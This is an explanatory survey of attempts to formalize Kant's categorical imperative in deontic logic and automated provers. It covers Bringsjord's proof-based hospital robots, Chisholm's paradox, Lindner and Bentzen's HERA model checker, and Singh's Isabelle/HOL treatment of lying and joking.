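# Formalizing Kant's categorical imperative in logic and automated theorem provers

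## What does it take to make a moral rule checkable by a machine?

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) held that every moral duty rests on a single principle of reason, which he called the categorical imperative. It is "categorical" because it binds people regardless of what they want. Kant worded it in several ways, and at least one version reads much like a procedure in which a person states what they propose to do and why, then tests whether it is permissible. Since the mid-2000s, a small number of philosophers and computer scientists have tried to write such tests in formal logic, so that software can determine whether an act is permissible and show the steps behind its answer.

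### Kant's two formulas

Kant's test applies to a maxim, the principle a person acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* divides a maxim into three parts: an act, the kind of circumstance that calls for it, and the end it is meant to achieve. In Kant's best-known example, someone who needs money considers borrowing it by promising to repay, with no intention of doing so. The maxim is roughly "When I need money, I will falsely promise to repay it in order to get a loan."

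Kant's first formulation, the Formula of Universal Law, requires you to act only on a maxim that you can at the same time will as a universal law. Following John Rawls and Onora O'Neill, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks it into steps. You state the maxim, then imagine it as a law of nature, so that everyone in those circumstances acts on it. You check whether your maxim is conceivable in such a world and, if it is, whether you could rationally will to act on it there. Borrowing money on a false promise fails the conceivability check. If everyone short of money made false promises, and everyone knew this, nobody would take anyone's word, and there would be no practice of promising for the borrower to exploit.

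A maxim that fails in this way yields a strict duty, which Kant calls "perfect", in this case never to make lying promises. Other maxims can be conceived as universal laws but cannot be rationally willed as such. A world in which people never help each other could exist, but nobody who will ever need help can rationally will it. The resulting duty is wide, or "imperfect", because one must adopt helping others as an end but has latitude about whom to help, when and how much.

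The other relevant version is the Formula of Humanity, which requires treating humanity, in yourself and others, never merely as a means but always also as an end. It still allows people to use one another. A passenger uses a taxi driver to cross town, for example, and pays a fare the driver has agreed to. The lender in Kant's example has agreed to a loan, but has had no chance to agree to giving money to someone who doesn't intend to repay it.

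The maxim "I will promise falsely" does not contradict itself, so a program applying the universal-law test can derive a contradiction only from added premises about how promising works: that if everyone lies this way, the lying becomes known, that people then stop believing promises, and that a promise nobody believes raises no money. A programmer has to write in these premises, which human readers supply without noticing.

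### Powers and the computable Kant

In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, the philosopher Thomas Powers (2006) thought it worthwhile to try formalizing Kant's ethics for a machine, because a rule-based ethical theory generates duties or rules for action, computers handle rules well, and Kant's first formulation of the categorical imperative offers a procedure that can be formalized. It is less clear what kind of procedure this is, and Powers considered three views.

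On the view Powers labels mere consistency, the machine makes straightforward deductions of actions from facts. His earlier paper, *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), describes a version in which the machine tests a maxim for consistency and sorts the act as forbidden, permissible or obligatory, perhaps with the help of subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules. The test can be vacuous, because a maxim with no background facts contradicts nothing and passes. Much of the moral judgment therefore falls to whoever writes the buttressing rules.

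What Powers calls the "commonsense practical reasoning" view draws on nonmonotonic logic, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. For example, we might conclude that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. This logic suits everyday premises about promising, which usually hold but have exceptions. On the view he calls "coherency", ethical deliberation resembles belief revision, the branch of logic that deals with what to give up when a new belief clashes with old ones. One could treat the borrower's maxim as a new commitment and check whether it fits with the borrower's other commitments.

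### Proving a verdict and checking one

Software can reach a moral verdict by proving it or by inspecting a case, and the two methods guarantee different things.

A theorem prover starts from axioms and searches for a proof that a statement follows from them. For example, the axioms "false promises are forbidden" and "this act is a false promise" prove that the act is forbidden, and this conclusion holds in every situation where both axioms are true. If the statement does not follow, a companion program called a model finder may find a countermodel, which is a situation where the axioms hold but the statement does not. A model checker takes a complete description of one situation (who acts, what the act causes, and what the agent's goal is) and computes whether the formula "this act is permissible" is true there. HERA, the program behind Lindner and Bentzen's version of the Formula of Humanity,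 is a model checker.

A model checker's answer covers only the situation described to it. A proof applies more broadly, but it is vacuous if its axioms are inconsistent, because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. A prover with such axioms can validly prove any act both permissible and forbidden.

### Robots that act only on proof

*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) set out the first worked programme in this field. It proposed that robots "only perform actions that can be proved ethically permissible" in a deontic logic chosen by humans, that is, a logic with operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. Its main argument is that we can trust proof more than testing, because a robot that has behaved well in every trial may still misbehave in the next one, whereas a proof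 covers all the cases at once. That is right as far as it goes, but it moves the risk into the axioms. If they describe a hospital badly, for example, a proof based on them is little guide to the real one.

Their method has these parts:

- an ethical code, which ethicists would normally write in English, together with its translation into formulas
- an "ethics-free" ontology, meaning a vocabulary (Medication, Patient) and general axioms about time, events and agents, for instance that "later than" is transitive
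- facts about the particular place, such as the floor plan of the hospital
- a prover that reasons over all of these together
- an interactive system through which humans can query the prover and reason about its results

When the prover cannot settle a case, the robot pauses and consults the humans. Bringsjord and colleagues insist on natural deduction, which is close to how mathematicians argue, because the humans have to follow the reasoning. Many provers instead use resolution, a method that few people can read.

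The user chooses which ethical code to put into the system. The paper states, "We express no preferences over ethical theories." The code could be utilitarian, Kantian or based on divine command theory. A hospital could also combine theories, using a utilitarian rule for the dosage of painkillers and a deontological one for mercy killing.

The simplest logic on offer is standard deontic logic, or SDL. It has one special operator, ○P, read "it ought to be the case that P". An act is forbidden if its omission ought to be the case (○¬P) and permitted if it is not forbidden (¬○¬P). SDL keeps all the tautologies of ordinary logic and adds two axioms:

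- ○(P → Q) → (○P → ○Q): obligation carries over from P to Q when the conditional is itself obligatory.
- ○P → ¬○¬P: nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

The logic has two rules of inference. By the first, Q follows from P and P → Q. By the second, if P is provable, then ○P ("it ought to be that P") is provable too. The second rule applies only to provable statements, so it does not imply that whatever is true ought to be.

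*Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2014) gives the usual interpretation of ○P, which is true when P holds in every ideal world reachable from the actual one. The axiom against conflicts ensures that there is at least one such world. ○P does not specify who is to act or for what purpose, so it cannot express a maxim.

### Two robots in intensive care

Bringsjord and colleagues therefore use a richer logic for their example, one by John Horty that represents agents. It has the operators ⊖(α, P), meaning "agent α ought to see to it that P", and Δ(α, P), meaning "agent α sees to it that P", but it still doesn't represent purposes.

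The example is set in a hospital in 2020, fourteen years in the future at the time of writing. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who will probably recover. Robot R2 looks after a patient in severe pain, whose medication is very expensive. R1 can perform the act *term*, which ends life support without human authorization so that the patient's organs can go to five people waiting for them. R2 can perform *delay*, which withholds the pain medication to save the hospital money. Of the four candidate codes, J is a harsh utilitarian code for R1, and J* contains J and extends it to R2. O is a common-sense code for R2, and O* contains O and extends it to R1. In symbols, J is written as J → ⊖(R1, term).

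The outcomes are also ranked. The best result, (+!!), occurs if both robots refrain. The result is (−) if only R2 misbehaves, (−!) if only R1 does, and (−!!) if both do. The query for each code is whether (+!!) can be proved from it.

| Code | R1 ought to | R2 ought to | Outcome if both comply | Is (+!!) provable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | perform *term* | (no rule) | (−!) or (−!!) | No |
| J* | perform *term* | perform *delay* | (−!!) | No |
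| O | (no rule) | refrain from *delay* | (+!!) or (−!) | No |
| O* | refrain from *term* | refrain from *delay* | (+!!) | Yes |

So only O* guarantees the best outcome. The "No" for O means only that things might go badly, because O leaves R1 without any rule. Under O, R1 can prove neither that *term* is permissible nor that refraining is, so a robot that acted only on proof would have to stop and ask. The query differs from the slogan because it compares whole codes by their results and doesn't test that safeguard.

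Proving that a robot does what it ought to do takes an extra assumption. Bringsjord and colleagues assume that robots meet their "stringent" obligations, written ⊖(α, ⊖(α, P)) → Δ(α, P), meaning that if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to P, then it does see to P. As printed, the assumption does not quite fit the codes, which contain only single obligations, such as ⊖(R1, ¬term). Reaching the "Yes" for O* therefore also requires a step from the single obligation to the doubled one. Horty's semantics appears to allow that step, because what an agent ought to do at a moment is the same on every future still open at that moment. But then every obligation is stringent, and the assumption amounts to saying that the robots do whatever they ought to do. Bringsjord and colleagues call the assumption natural and liken it to a theorem of modal logic, but it is a claim about hardware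 and software that one bug would falsify.

One can avoid the assumption by proving a weaker result. Furbach and colleagues rebuilt the example in SDL and used the prover Hyper to show that O* is incompatible with any ideal world in which (+!!) fails. Under O*, then, the best outcome holds in all ideal worlds, whether or not actual robots meet that ideal. J, J* and O again fail to guarantee this outcome. Their paper *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015) reports that the proof took Hyper 2.6 seconds.

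The example does not apply Kant's test. It contains no maxims, universalizes nothing, and has no formula about treating a patient as a means. Even J is utilitarian in name only, since no formula weighs the five lives against the one. Somebody had already decided what each code required, and the prover derived the consequences. A Kantian hospital could write "R1 ought not to perform *term*" into its code, and the proof would look exactly like the one for O*. The 2006 method leaves deriving that line from the categorical imperative to whoever supplies the code.

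### When somebody has already done wrong

The method is meant to produce robots that take only permissible actions and perform all their obligatory ones. It does not cover situations that are already immoral, and Bringsjord and colleagues concede that the humans working with the robots will create many of these. They illustrate the difficulty with a paradox that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Let *s* be "Jones performs lifesaving surgery" and *t* "Jones tells the patient that he is going to".

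1. ○s. Jones ought to perform the surgery.
2. ○(s → t). It ought to be that if Jones performs it, he tells the patient.
3. ¬s → ○¬t. If Jones does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬s. Jones does not perform it.
5. ○s → ○t, from line 2 by the axiom that carries obligation over.
6. ○t, from lines 1 and 5.
7. ○¬t, from lines 3 and 4.
8. ¬○¬t, from line 6 by the axiom against conflicts. This contradicts line 7.

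Lines 1 to 4 describe an ordinary failure in a hospital, but in SDL they are contradictory. A robot with those four lines among its axioms can prove every action permissible, so requiring it to act only on proof stops being a safeguard once a human has failed in a duty. Promises have the same structure. You ought to keep your word, and if you are not going to, you ought to do something that you otherwise ought not to do.

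Rewriting the lines does not help much. Writing line 2 as s → ○t, to match line 3, removes the contradiction, but the new line already follows from line 4. Writing line 3 as ○(¬s → ¬t), to match line 2, makes it follow from line 1. Either way, a sentence that carries information in English becomes redundant in the logic. Furbach and colleagues found the same trade-off when they ran a variant about theft and punishment through Hyper.

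In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues replied that deontic logics able to handle such cases exist and that they were working to mechanize them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* sorts the proposed repairs into those that change the obligation operator, those that change the "if", and those that bring in agents or time. Dyadic deontic logic, which makes every obligation relative to a condition, is a common choice. Many philosophers believe that the now orthodox semantics, which ranks worlds from better to worse, escapes the paradox, but Won argues in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited* that it still has trouble with how people reason about violated duties.

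The paper acknowledges that reasoning gets slower as a logic becomes more expressive. It estimates that code, ontology and local facts would together come to no more than about four million formulas, a size it considers manageable for provers of the time. The hospital example has only a dozen or so formulas, so it doesn't test that estimate. Its rules are also simpler than most moral rules. Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids harming humans, needs a formula that ranges over all states of affairs injurious to any human, and the paper says this takes a more expressive logic than any it uses. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) has since made progress by giving a proof-search algorithm that always terminates for the "sees to it that" family of logics, which includes Horty's.

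The reply on generality is that if humans cannot formulate an ethical code for a robot, the approach is "impotent", and that nobody should then put the robot in life-or-death situations.

### What the group built next

Bringsjord's laboratory at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute moved on to a richer system, the deontic cognitive event calculus. It has operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires and intends, each tied to a time, so it can now represent purposes. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) sets out a fragment of the calculus in which every obligation carries a condition. The inference from obligation to action is weaker than in 2006. If an agent believes that it ought to do something when a condition holds, and believes that the condition holds, it acquires that action as a goal.

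Their prover, ShadowProver, uses a method that *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) also describes. Ordinary first-order provers are fast but can make invalid inferences inside operators such as "believes". For example, someone may believe that the surgeon is in the building without believing that the thief is, even if the surgeon is the thief. ShadowProver replaces each such formula with an opaque symbol and runs an ordinary prover. If that fails, it applies special rules for belief and obligation and tries again. As of 2019, Govindarajulu and colleagues had not yet proved the algorithm sound and complete.

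The group's main ethical subject became the doctrine of double effect, under which a harmful act can be permissible if, among other things, the agent does not intend the harm, does not use it as a means, and brings about enough net good. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) simulates an AI that guards guns. The AI proved in under a second that it must lock a mass shooter's weapon, and in three seconds that it must not block the shot that stops him. The second proof omits one of the paper's own conditions, that the agent would rather not have had to act, because the counterfactual reasoning is too hard. The first proof relies on a rule that nobody may knowingly prevent another person from reaching a goal unless double effect overrides it. This rule is too broad, since a chess player who spots and blocks an opponent's plan would need that override,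 but the prover cannot detect the problem.

The doctrine of double effect has a clause on means that resembles Kant's Formula of Humanity, but it concerns bad effects rather than persons. The RAIR Lab's publication list for 2017 to 2022 includes titles on virtue ethics, self-sacrifice and "ethical operating systems", but none that mentions Kant. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu also contributed to a joint position paper, *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* (2023).

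Other researchers have written rules for robots in logics that allow exceptions. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) uses defeasible deontic logic, in which a higher-priority rule overrides a lower-priority one when the two conflict, but people still write the rules and set the priorities.

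## How can a program tell whether someone is used merely as a means?

In the systems described so far, people write the moral rules and the software works out what follows from them. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) instead provides one general rule, based on the Formula of Humanity, and leaves people to describe each case. Under this rule, an act that uses someone as a means must also aim to benefit that person. A program can check this if it is given whom the act affects, whether it affects them for better or worse, and what the agent is trying to achieve.

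### Describing a case

The description takes the form of a "Kantian causal agency model", which contains:

- the actions open to the agent, exactly one of which happens
- background facts that the agent does not control
- the possible consequences
- a structural equation for each consequence, stating what makes it true
- the goals of each action, chosen from the consequences
- the "moral patients", meaning everyone whose treatment matters, including the agent
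- an "affects" relation, which records who is affected by which action or consequence, and whether positively or negatively

For example, someone presses a light switch to read. The equations are *lightOn := press ∧ ¬bulbBroken* and *canReadBook := lightOn*. Given the action and the background facts, the program solves the equations to find which consequences occur. The equations must not form a loop, so there is always exactly one answer. The model represents what the agent knows, so an agent who does not know that an act affects someone does not count as using that person.

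The program uses a "but-for" test to decide what causes what. X is a but-for cause of Y if both are true and Y would have been false without X. To check this, the program forces X to be false, overriding X's equation, and recalculates Y. If the bulb works, pressing the switch is a but-for cause of being able to read.

The test fails when there is a backup cause. In Lindner and Bentzen's example, someone shoots a person who is already dying of poison. The victim would have died anyway, so under the test the shot does not count as a cause of death. Lindner and Bentzen accept this limitation because none of their cases involves a backup cause.

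### The definitions

An act treats a person as an end if it meets two conditions, which can be called the benefit clause and the no-harm clause:

- **Benefit clause:** at least one goal of the act affects the person positively.
- **No-harm clause:** no goal of the act affects the person negatively.

Lindner and Bentzen offer two definitions of treating a person as a means:

- **Reading 1:** the person is affected by the act, or by something it causes, and whatever affects them is a but-for cause of one of the goals.
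- **Reading 2:** the person is affected by the act or by anything it causes, whether or not this helps to achieve a goal.

The act is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also someone it treats as an end. In symbols, Means(p) → End(p) must be true for every patient p.

Reading 1 is closer to the ordinary idea of using someone. Oddly, though, it makes every goal a but-for cause of itself, so anyone affected by a goal automatically counts as a means. This causes no problem when the goal benefits them, and it lets the rule forbid spite. If Bob's goal is to hurt Alice, she counts as a means to that goal, and hurting her violates the no-harm clause.

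Backup causes create a more serious gap. Suppose Bob sends one false promise to two lenders, Alice and Carol, and each sends him enough to cover his rent. Either payment alone would have been enough, so neither is a but-for cause of his goal. If the model records each lender's loss as an effect of her payment, Bob has used neither of them under Reading 1, and the rule permits the fraud. Reading 2 forbids it, and so does Reading 1 if the model records the losses as effects of sending the message.

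Reading 2 forbids much more than fraud. Suppose Bob sings in the bath for his own pleasure, knowing that his neighbour enjoys hearing it. Reading 2 forbids the singing because it affects the neighbour, whose pleasure is not one of Bob's goals. Lindner and Bentzen leave the choice of reading to the modeller.

### What HERA takes in and gives back

The rule runs in HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), a software library that Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, had introduced with other principles, such as utilitarianism and double effect. The user writes the model as a text file. This is the file for a man, Bob, who kills himself:

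| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| actions | suicide | the only act in the model |
| background | (empty) | no outside facts matter |
| consequences | dead | what may result |
| patients | Bob | the only person who counts here |
| mechanisms | dead: suicide | he dies if he performs the act |
| affects | suicide: Bob, +; dead: nobody | the act affects Bob, his death does not |
| goals | suicide: dead | he acts in order to die |

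The user loads the file, sets *suicide* to true and asks whether Bob is a means under Reading 1. HERA returns True, because the act affects him and causes the goal. It returns False when asked whether he is an end, because the goal does not affect him. It also returns False when asked whether the act satisfies the categorical imperative.

### The cases that the rule decides

Lindner and Bentzen compare the suicide with a man who has his leg amputated to survive. They also describe Bob giving Alice flowers because her delight will please Celia, and Bob borrowing $100 from Alice on a false promise to repay it. They use the standard trolley case, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one.

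| Act | Goal | Person tested | Means? | End? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Bob is dead | Bob | Yes | No, fails the benefit clause | Forbidden |
| Amputation | Bob survives | Bob | Yes | Yes | Permitted |
| Flowers | Celia is happy | Alice | Yes | No, fails the benefit clause | Forbidden |
| Flowers | Celia and Alice are happy | Alice | Yes | Yes | Permitted |
| False promise | Bob keeps the $100 forever | Alice | Yes | No, fails both clauses | Forbidden |
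| Pulling the lever | The five survive | The one | Only under Reading 2 | No, fails the benefit clause | Permitted under Reading 1, forbidden under Reading 2 |

In the trolley case, the five would survive even if the one person also survived, so that person's death does not help achieve the goal. Reading 1 therefore permits pulling the lever.

Utilitarianism and double effect would both permit the gift of flowers, since everyone gains and nobody is harmed, but the Kantian rule forbids it unless Bob also wants Alice to be happy. In the amputation case, the Kantian rule is more lenient than double effect, which strictly speaking never allows a harmful means.

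The rule is also very demanding. Lindner and Bentzen point out that under it, a taxi passenger must have the driver's earnings among their goals, and someone fighting off a would-be murderer must aim to keep the murderer out of jail.

### Failing to help, and wasting a talent

The basic rule does not require anyone to help. In the model, Alice is drowning after an accident, and Bob can either *rescue* or *refrain*. The equation for her drowning is *drown := accident ∧ ¬rescue*. Since *refrain* does not appear in it, refraining cannot be a but-for cause of the drowning. Lindner and Möllney explain in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* that HERA treats refraining this way by design, to separate causing harm from letting it happen. Bob uses nobody as a means by refraining, so the rule permits it vacuously.

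To recover the duty to help, Lindner and Bentzen add a "meritorious principle", which requires the agent to choose a permitted action whose goals benefit the most people. Rescuing Alice has a goal that benefits her, while refraining has no goals, so Bob must rescue her.

This principle depends on how many people benefit, not on how much each one gains. Suppose Bob could also hand out ice cream to ten children on the beach. The basic rule permits this too, since handing out ice cream does not cause the drowning and its goal benefits ten people. The meritorious principle then requires Bob to hand out ice cream while Alice drowns. Lindner and Bentzen mention a possible second condition, preventing harm to as many people as possible, which would favour the rescue. They do not say which condition takes priority when the two conflict.

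Counting people is also hard to reconcile with Kant's ethics. In *Dignity and Respect*, Paul Formosa argues that the Formula of Humanity requires us to respect each person, not to maximize anything. Three people do not have three times the dignity of one. The meritorious principle also removes the latitude of a wide duty, because it leaves a choice only when there is a tie.

Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that they cannot handle Kant's example of wasted talent. Bob could become a great artist but would rather be lazy and enjoy life. Neither option uses anyone, and both have a goal that benefits Bob, so the basic rule permits both and the meritorious principle ranks them equally. Adding an audience that would enjoy his art would produce the right verdict for the wrong reason, because Kant considers developing one's talents a duty to oneself. Formosa explains this duty by arguing that developing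 our abilities makes us better able to pursue whatever ends we set ourselves. The model records who benefits but cannot represent abilities of this kind.

### Describing the suicide differently

In Lindner and Bentzen's account of the suicide case, Bob wants relief from severe pain. Their model gives death as his goal and leaves the pain out. A model that follows their own description more closely would look like this:

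- **Consequences:** *dead* and *relieved*
- **Equations:** *dead := suicide* and *relieved := dead*
- **Effects on Bob:** *suicide* and *dead* are negative, *relieved* is positive
- **Goal:** *relieved*

Bob is still a means, but now he is also an end, because his only goal benefits him. The rule permits the suicide under both readings. As in the amputation case, Bob goes through something harmful to reach a goal that is good for him. Listing death as a harm makes no difference, because the no-harm clause applies only to goals.

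Lindner and Bentzen argue that Bob cannot benefit from his own death because it destroys him, and they could reply that the same is true of relief that comes only with death. This is a reasonable position, but the definitions do not supply this claim about death, so the modeller has to enter it in the "affects" field. It also fits poorly with the purpose Kant describes, "to maintain a tolerable condition up to the end of life" in the translation Formosa quotes, because that kind of benefit would come while Bob is still alive.

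Formosa distinguishes the two cases by their effect on Bob's rational capacities, not by whether he benefits. Formosa argues that these capacities are worth more than any end we merely happen to want, so it is wrong to destroy them for comfort, whereas amputating a leg to survive preserves them. He allows that the argument may not apply to someone whose terminal illness has already destroyed their capacity for rational agency. He also thinks a soldier may throw himself on a grenade to save others, because their lives are worth no less than his.

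HERA researchers Lindner and Möllney found that HERA's "deontological" principle, which is separate from its Kantian rule, permits pulling the lever in a trolley case, contrary to many textbooks. Marking the act itself as bad reverses the verdict. They concluded that moral judgment depends on how one models a situation as well as on one's principles. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) objects to the Kantian rule itself, arguing that its verdicts rest on an "informal and subjective notion of affect". *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) raises the practical concern that a person has to build HERA's causal model in advance and the agent cannot revise it when circumstances change.

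### Benefit instead of consent

The false-promise model records that Bob borrows $100 and keeps it, and that this is good for him and bad for Alice. It includes no promise, lie or agreement, so it would describe a theft equally well if the action were renamed. The act is wrong in the model because Alice loses out, whereas Kant thinks it is wrong because she cannot consent to it.

Formosa explains this in terms of a shared action. Two chess players each want to win, but they agree to play chess and both know what that involves. Alice and Bob do not share an understanding of what they are doing together.

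The difference matters when a lie benefits the person deceived. Suppose Bob gets the $100 by the same false promise and uses it to pay off a debt that Alice has decided to leave unpaid. He thinks paying it will make her better off. His goal benefits her, so Lindner and Bentzen's rule permits the lie. Formosa's account forbids it, because promoting someone's happiness does not entitle you to bypass their consent, even if you are right about what will make them happy.

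Ordinary trade raises the opposite problem. Lindner and Bentzen's rule forbids a taxi ride if the passenger doesn't care whether the driver earns anything, even if the driver is willing. Formosa's account permits such purchases. It also permits self-defence without any concern for the attacker's future, because the attacker has forced violent terms on the victim and cannot complain when the victim acts on them.

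A modeller could add a variable for whether Alice agreed, which would handle the taxi and the lie. This would not be enough for Formosa, who asks what a person could rationally consent to, not only what they actually agreed to. An unconscious woman cannot agree to CPR, but performing it is permissible. A criminal's refusal does not make an arrest wrong, and someone who agrees to be a slave has not given anyone permission to enslave them. The modeller would also have to specify the cases in which actual agreement does not determine whether an act is permissible.

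Formosa's interpretation is also only one of several. He notes that Barbara Herman thinks the Formula of Humanity depends on the Formula of Universal Law for its content, while Allen Wood thinks it needs separate premises about which acts express disrespect. If Wood is right, any program that applies the Formula of Humanity will need moral premises that the formula doesn't supply.

Lindner and Bentzen call their work a "rational reconstruction" and aim to show that their interpretation of Kant's ideas can contribute to machine ethics. They do not claim to have captured what Kant meant, which is a fair answer to the complaint that their rule is not really his. Formosa also calls his account a rational reconstruction, though his keeps consent and rational capacities. But Lindner and Bentzen also want a procedure that decides whether specific acts are permissible, and eventually "automatic moral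 judgments in line with Kant" in care robots and self-driving cars. For that purpose, it matters that their rule gives opposite verdicts on two reasonable descriptions of the same suicide.

### Later tests of the rule

*Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) tests the rule in a model of a smart home that can turn on a games console to keep noisy children quiet. A utilitarian version turns it on whether a parent wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. The Kantian version turns it on only for the wrapping, because in the model the children benefit from the wrapping but not from the parent's television. The children enjoy the games in both cases, but their enjoyment is not the goal.

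The researchers found that users had difficulty specifying the goals of each action. They therefore gave the home a general list of goals and had the program treat any listed consequence as a goal of every action that causes it. This is easier for users, but a listed consequence now counts as a goal even when the person isn't acting for its sake. In the flowers case, if Alice's happiness is on the list, giving her flowers passes automatically, even if the only reason for the gift is to please Celia.

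The rule also only forbids actions. On an ordinary evening, it permits both turning on the lights and evacuating the house, so Dennis and colleagues used the utilitarian program to choose among the permitted actions. They proved automatically that both versions evacuate the house if there is a fire.

This test involved no human participants. In 2018 Lindner and Bentzen wrote that they were investigating whether people find Kantian reasoning appropriate in social robots, but two related studies with human participants tested other questions. In *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, Stellmach and Lindner showed 80 people a video of a robot saying that it would push a man off a bridge to save five others. Participants who had not heard of trolley problems before blamed the robot more if it sounded unsure. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically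 Generated Explanations* (2022), Krarup, Lindner and colleagues found that explanations help people understand the principles behind a robot's plan. The principles were utilitarianism, "do no harm" and a form of deontology that forbids any action marked as bad in the model. None of them tests whether the plan uses anyone as a means.

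## Can a theorem prover apply the universal-law test?

In 2018, Lindner and Bentzen described formalizing the Formula of Universal Law as, in effect, an open problem. In *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022), Singh added the formula to a deontic logic and used the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL to derive verdicts from it. In 2026, *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* still described the problem as open, with Singh's work as the one exception. Singh's proofs reproduce some well-known Kantian verdicts, but the definitions as printed prohibit jokes as well as lies.

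### What counts as a contradiction

A maxim fails the universal-law test if it contradicts itself once everyone acts on it, but philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction Kant meant. On the logical reading, a maxim fails if universal adoption would make the act impossible. False promising fails because it depends on the convention of promising, which would not survive if everyone made false promises. Killing depends on no convention and would still be possible if everyone did it, so it involves no contradiction on this reading.

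Singh adopts the practical reading from Korsgaard's *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (1985). On this reading, a maxim fails if its act would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone acted on it. For example, a false promise would not get a borrower money if everyone made false promises, because nobody would believe them. Singh also applies the reading to a mother who kills her crying children so that she can sleep. She must be alive to sleep, and if all mothers killed loud children, her own mother might have killed her.

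The argument about the mother is weaker than the one about promising. She has already survived childhood, so she would get her sleep tonight even if every other mother acted as she does. A contradiction appears only if the universal law also covers her own infancy. *About the Groundwork*, a commentary on the book in which Kant set out the test, concludes that neither reading can produce a contradiction in cases of homicide or bodily harm.

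Singh considers the debate over interpretation close to settled, but it has continued since. Kleingeld's *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation* (2023) defends a rival view, on which the contradiction lies in willing at once that the maxim be your own and that it be a universal law.

### Obligation in a context

Singh uses dyadic deontic logic, in which O{A|B} means that A is obligatory in context B. The version chosen is by the logicians Carmo and Jones, who designed it for cases like Chisholm's paradox. A context is a set of possible worlds, and a function called *ob* gives the propositions that are obligatory in each context. Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018), in *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, list five conditions on this function. In words, they are:

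- Nothing impossible is obligatory.
- If two propositions are true at the same worlds within a context, then either both are obligatory there or neither is.
- If several propositions are obligatory in a context and can all be true there together, it is obligatory that they all be true.
- If A is obligatory in a narrow context, then in any wider context it is obligatory that A be true if the narrow context arises.
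- An obligation carries over to any narrower context in which people can still fulfil it.

Powers thought a Kantian machine might need nonmonotonic logic. Singh answers that dyadic deontic logic lets obligations lapse as the context changes. But under the last condition, an obligation lapses only when it has become impossible to fulfil. If you ought not to lie in general, you also ought not to lie when a murderer is at the door, because you can still avoid lying, so any exception has to come from how the maxim is stated.

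Benzmüller and colleagues translated the deontic logic into higher-order logic (HOL), which can generalize about properties and functions as well as individuals. Each formula becomes a function that returns true or false at each world. They call the translation "faithful" because they proved that a formula is valid in the deontic logic exactly when its translation is valid in HOL. Existing HOL provers can therefore handle obligations too. Singh's subtitle, "A Faithful Implementation", is a claim about faithfulness to Kant, and this proof has no bearing on it.

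Isabelle can use automatic provers, but it accepts a proof only after checking every step with a small core program, which is about 2,500 lines long according to Diekmann's *Einführung in Mathematische Modellierung mit Isabelle/HOL am Beispiel Philosophie* (2023). Isabelle is therefore very unlikely to accept an invalid proof, but it can still accept a bad definition.

### Singh's definitions

Singh's additions to the Isabelle version of this logic come to about 100 lines of code. The definitions are:

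- **Maxim:** a triple (C, A, G), meaning "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G".
- **Willing:** person *s* wills the maxim if C → A(*s*) at every world. Whenever the circumstances hold, *s* does the act.
- **Effective:** the maxim is effective for *s* if, at every world, G is true exactly when *s* wills the maxim.
- **Not universalizable:** if everyone wills the maxim, it is not effective for *s*.
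- **Well-formed:** ¬(C → G) and ¬(C → A(*s*)) at every world. Singh's intention is that the circumstances should not already contain the goal or the act.
- **Formula of Universal Law:** if a maxim is well-formed for *s* and not universalizable, it is prohibited for *s*.

Singh does not print a definition of "prohibited", which would ordinarily mean that in circumstances C it is obligatory not to do A.

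The well-formedness clause has no precedent in the Kantian literature. Singh added it after finding that the axiom is inconsistent without it. Suppose a maxim pairs an act that happens at every world with a goal that is achieved at none. Everyone wills this maxim and it never works, so without some such clause the axiom would require people to avoid an unavoidable act, and the logic rules out impossible obligations. Singh's own example of a badly formed maxim is eating breakfast, when eating breakfast, in order to eat breakfast. Such a maxim cannot guide anyone's action, and Singh presents its exclusion as an example of automated ethics helping philosophers make progress.

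### Lies, jokes and a murderer at the door

Singh first derives that lying is prohibited. A lie is a maxim whose act requires knowingly uttering a falsehood and whose goal requires someone to believe it. The main factual assumption is a "convention of trust", under which nobody believes a statement if everyone utters it as a falsehood. So if everyone lied, no lie would achieve its goal.

Some critics say Kant's ban on lying would also rule out joking. Korsgaard replies that jokes aim to amuse and do not depend on deception. Singh therefore defines a joke as knowingly uttering a falsehood for a goal that does not require anyone to believe it, and keeps the convention of trust. If everyone told the same tall story, nobody would believe it, but people could still laugh, so joking is permissible.

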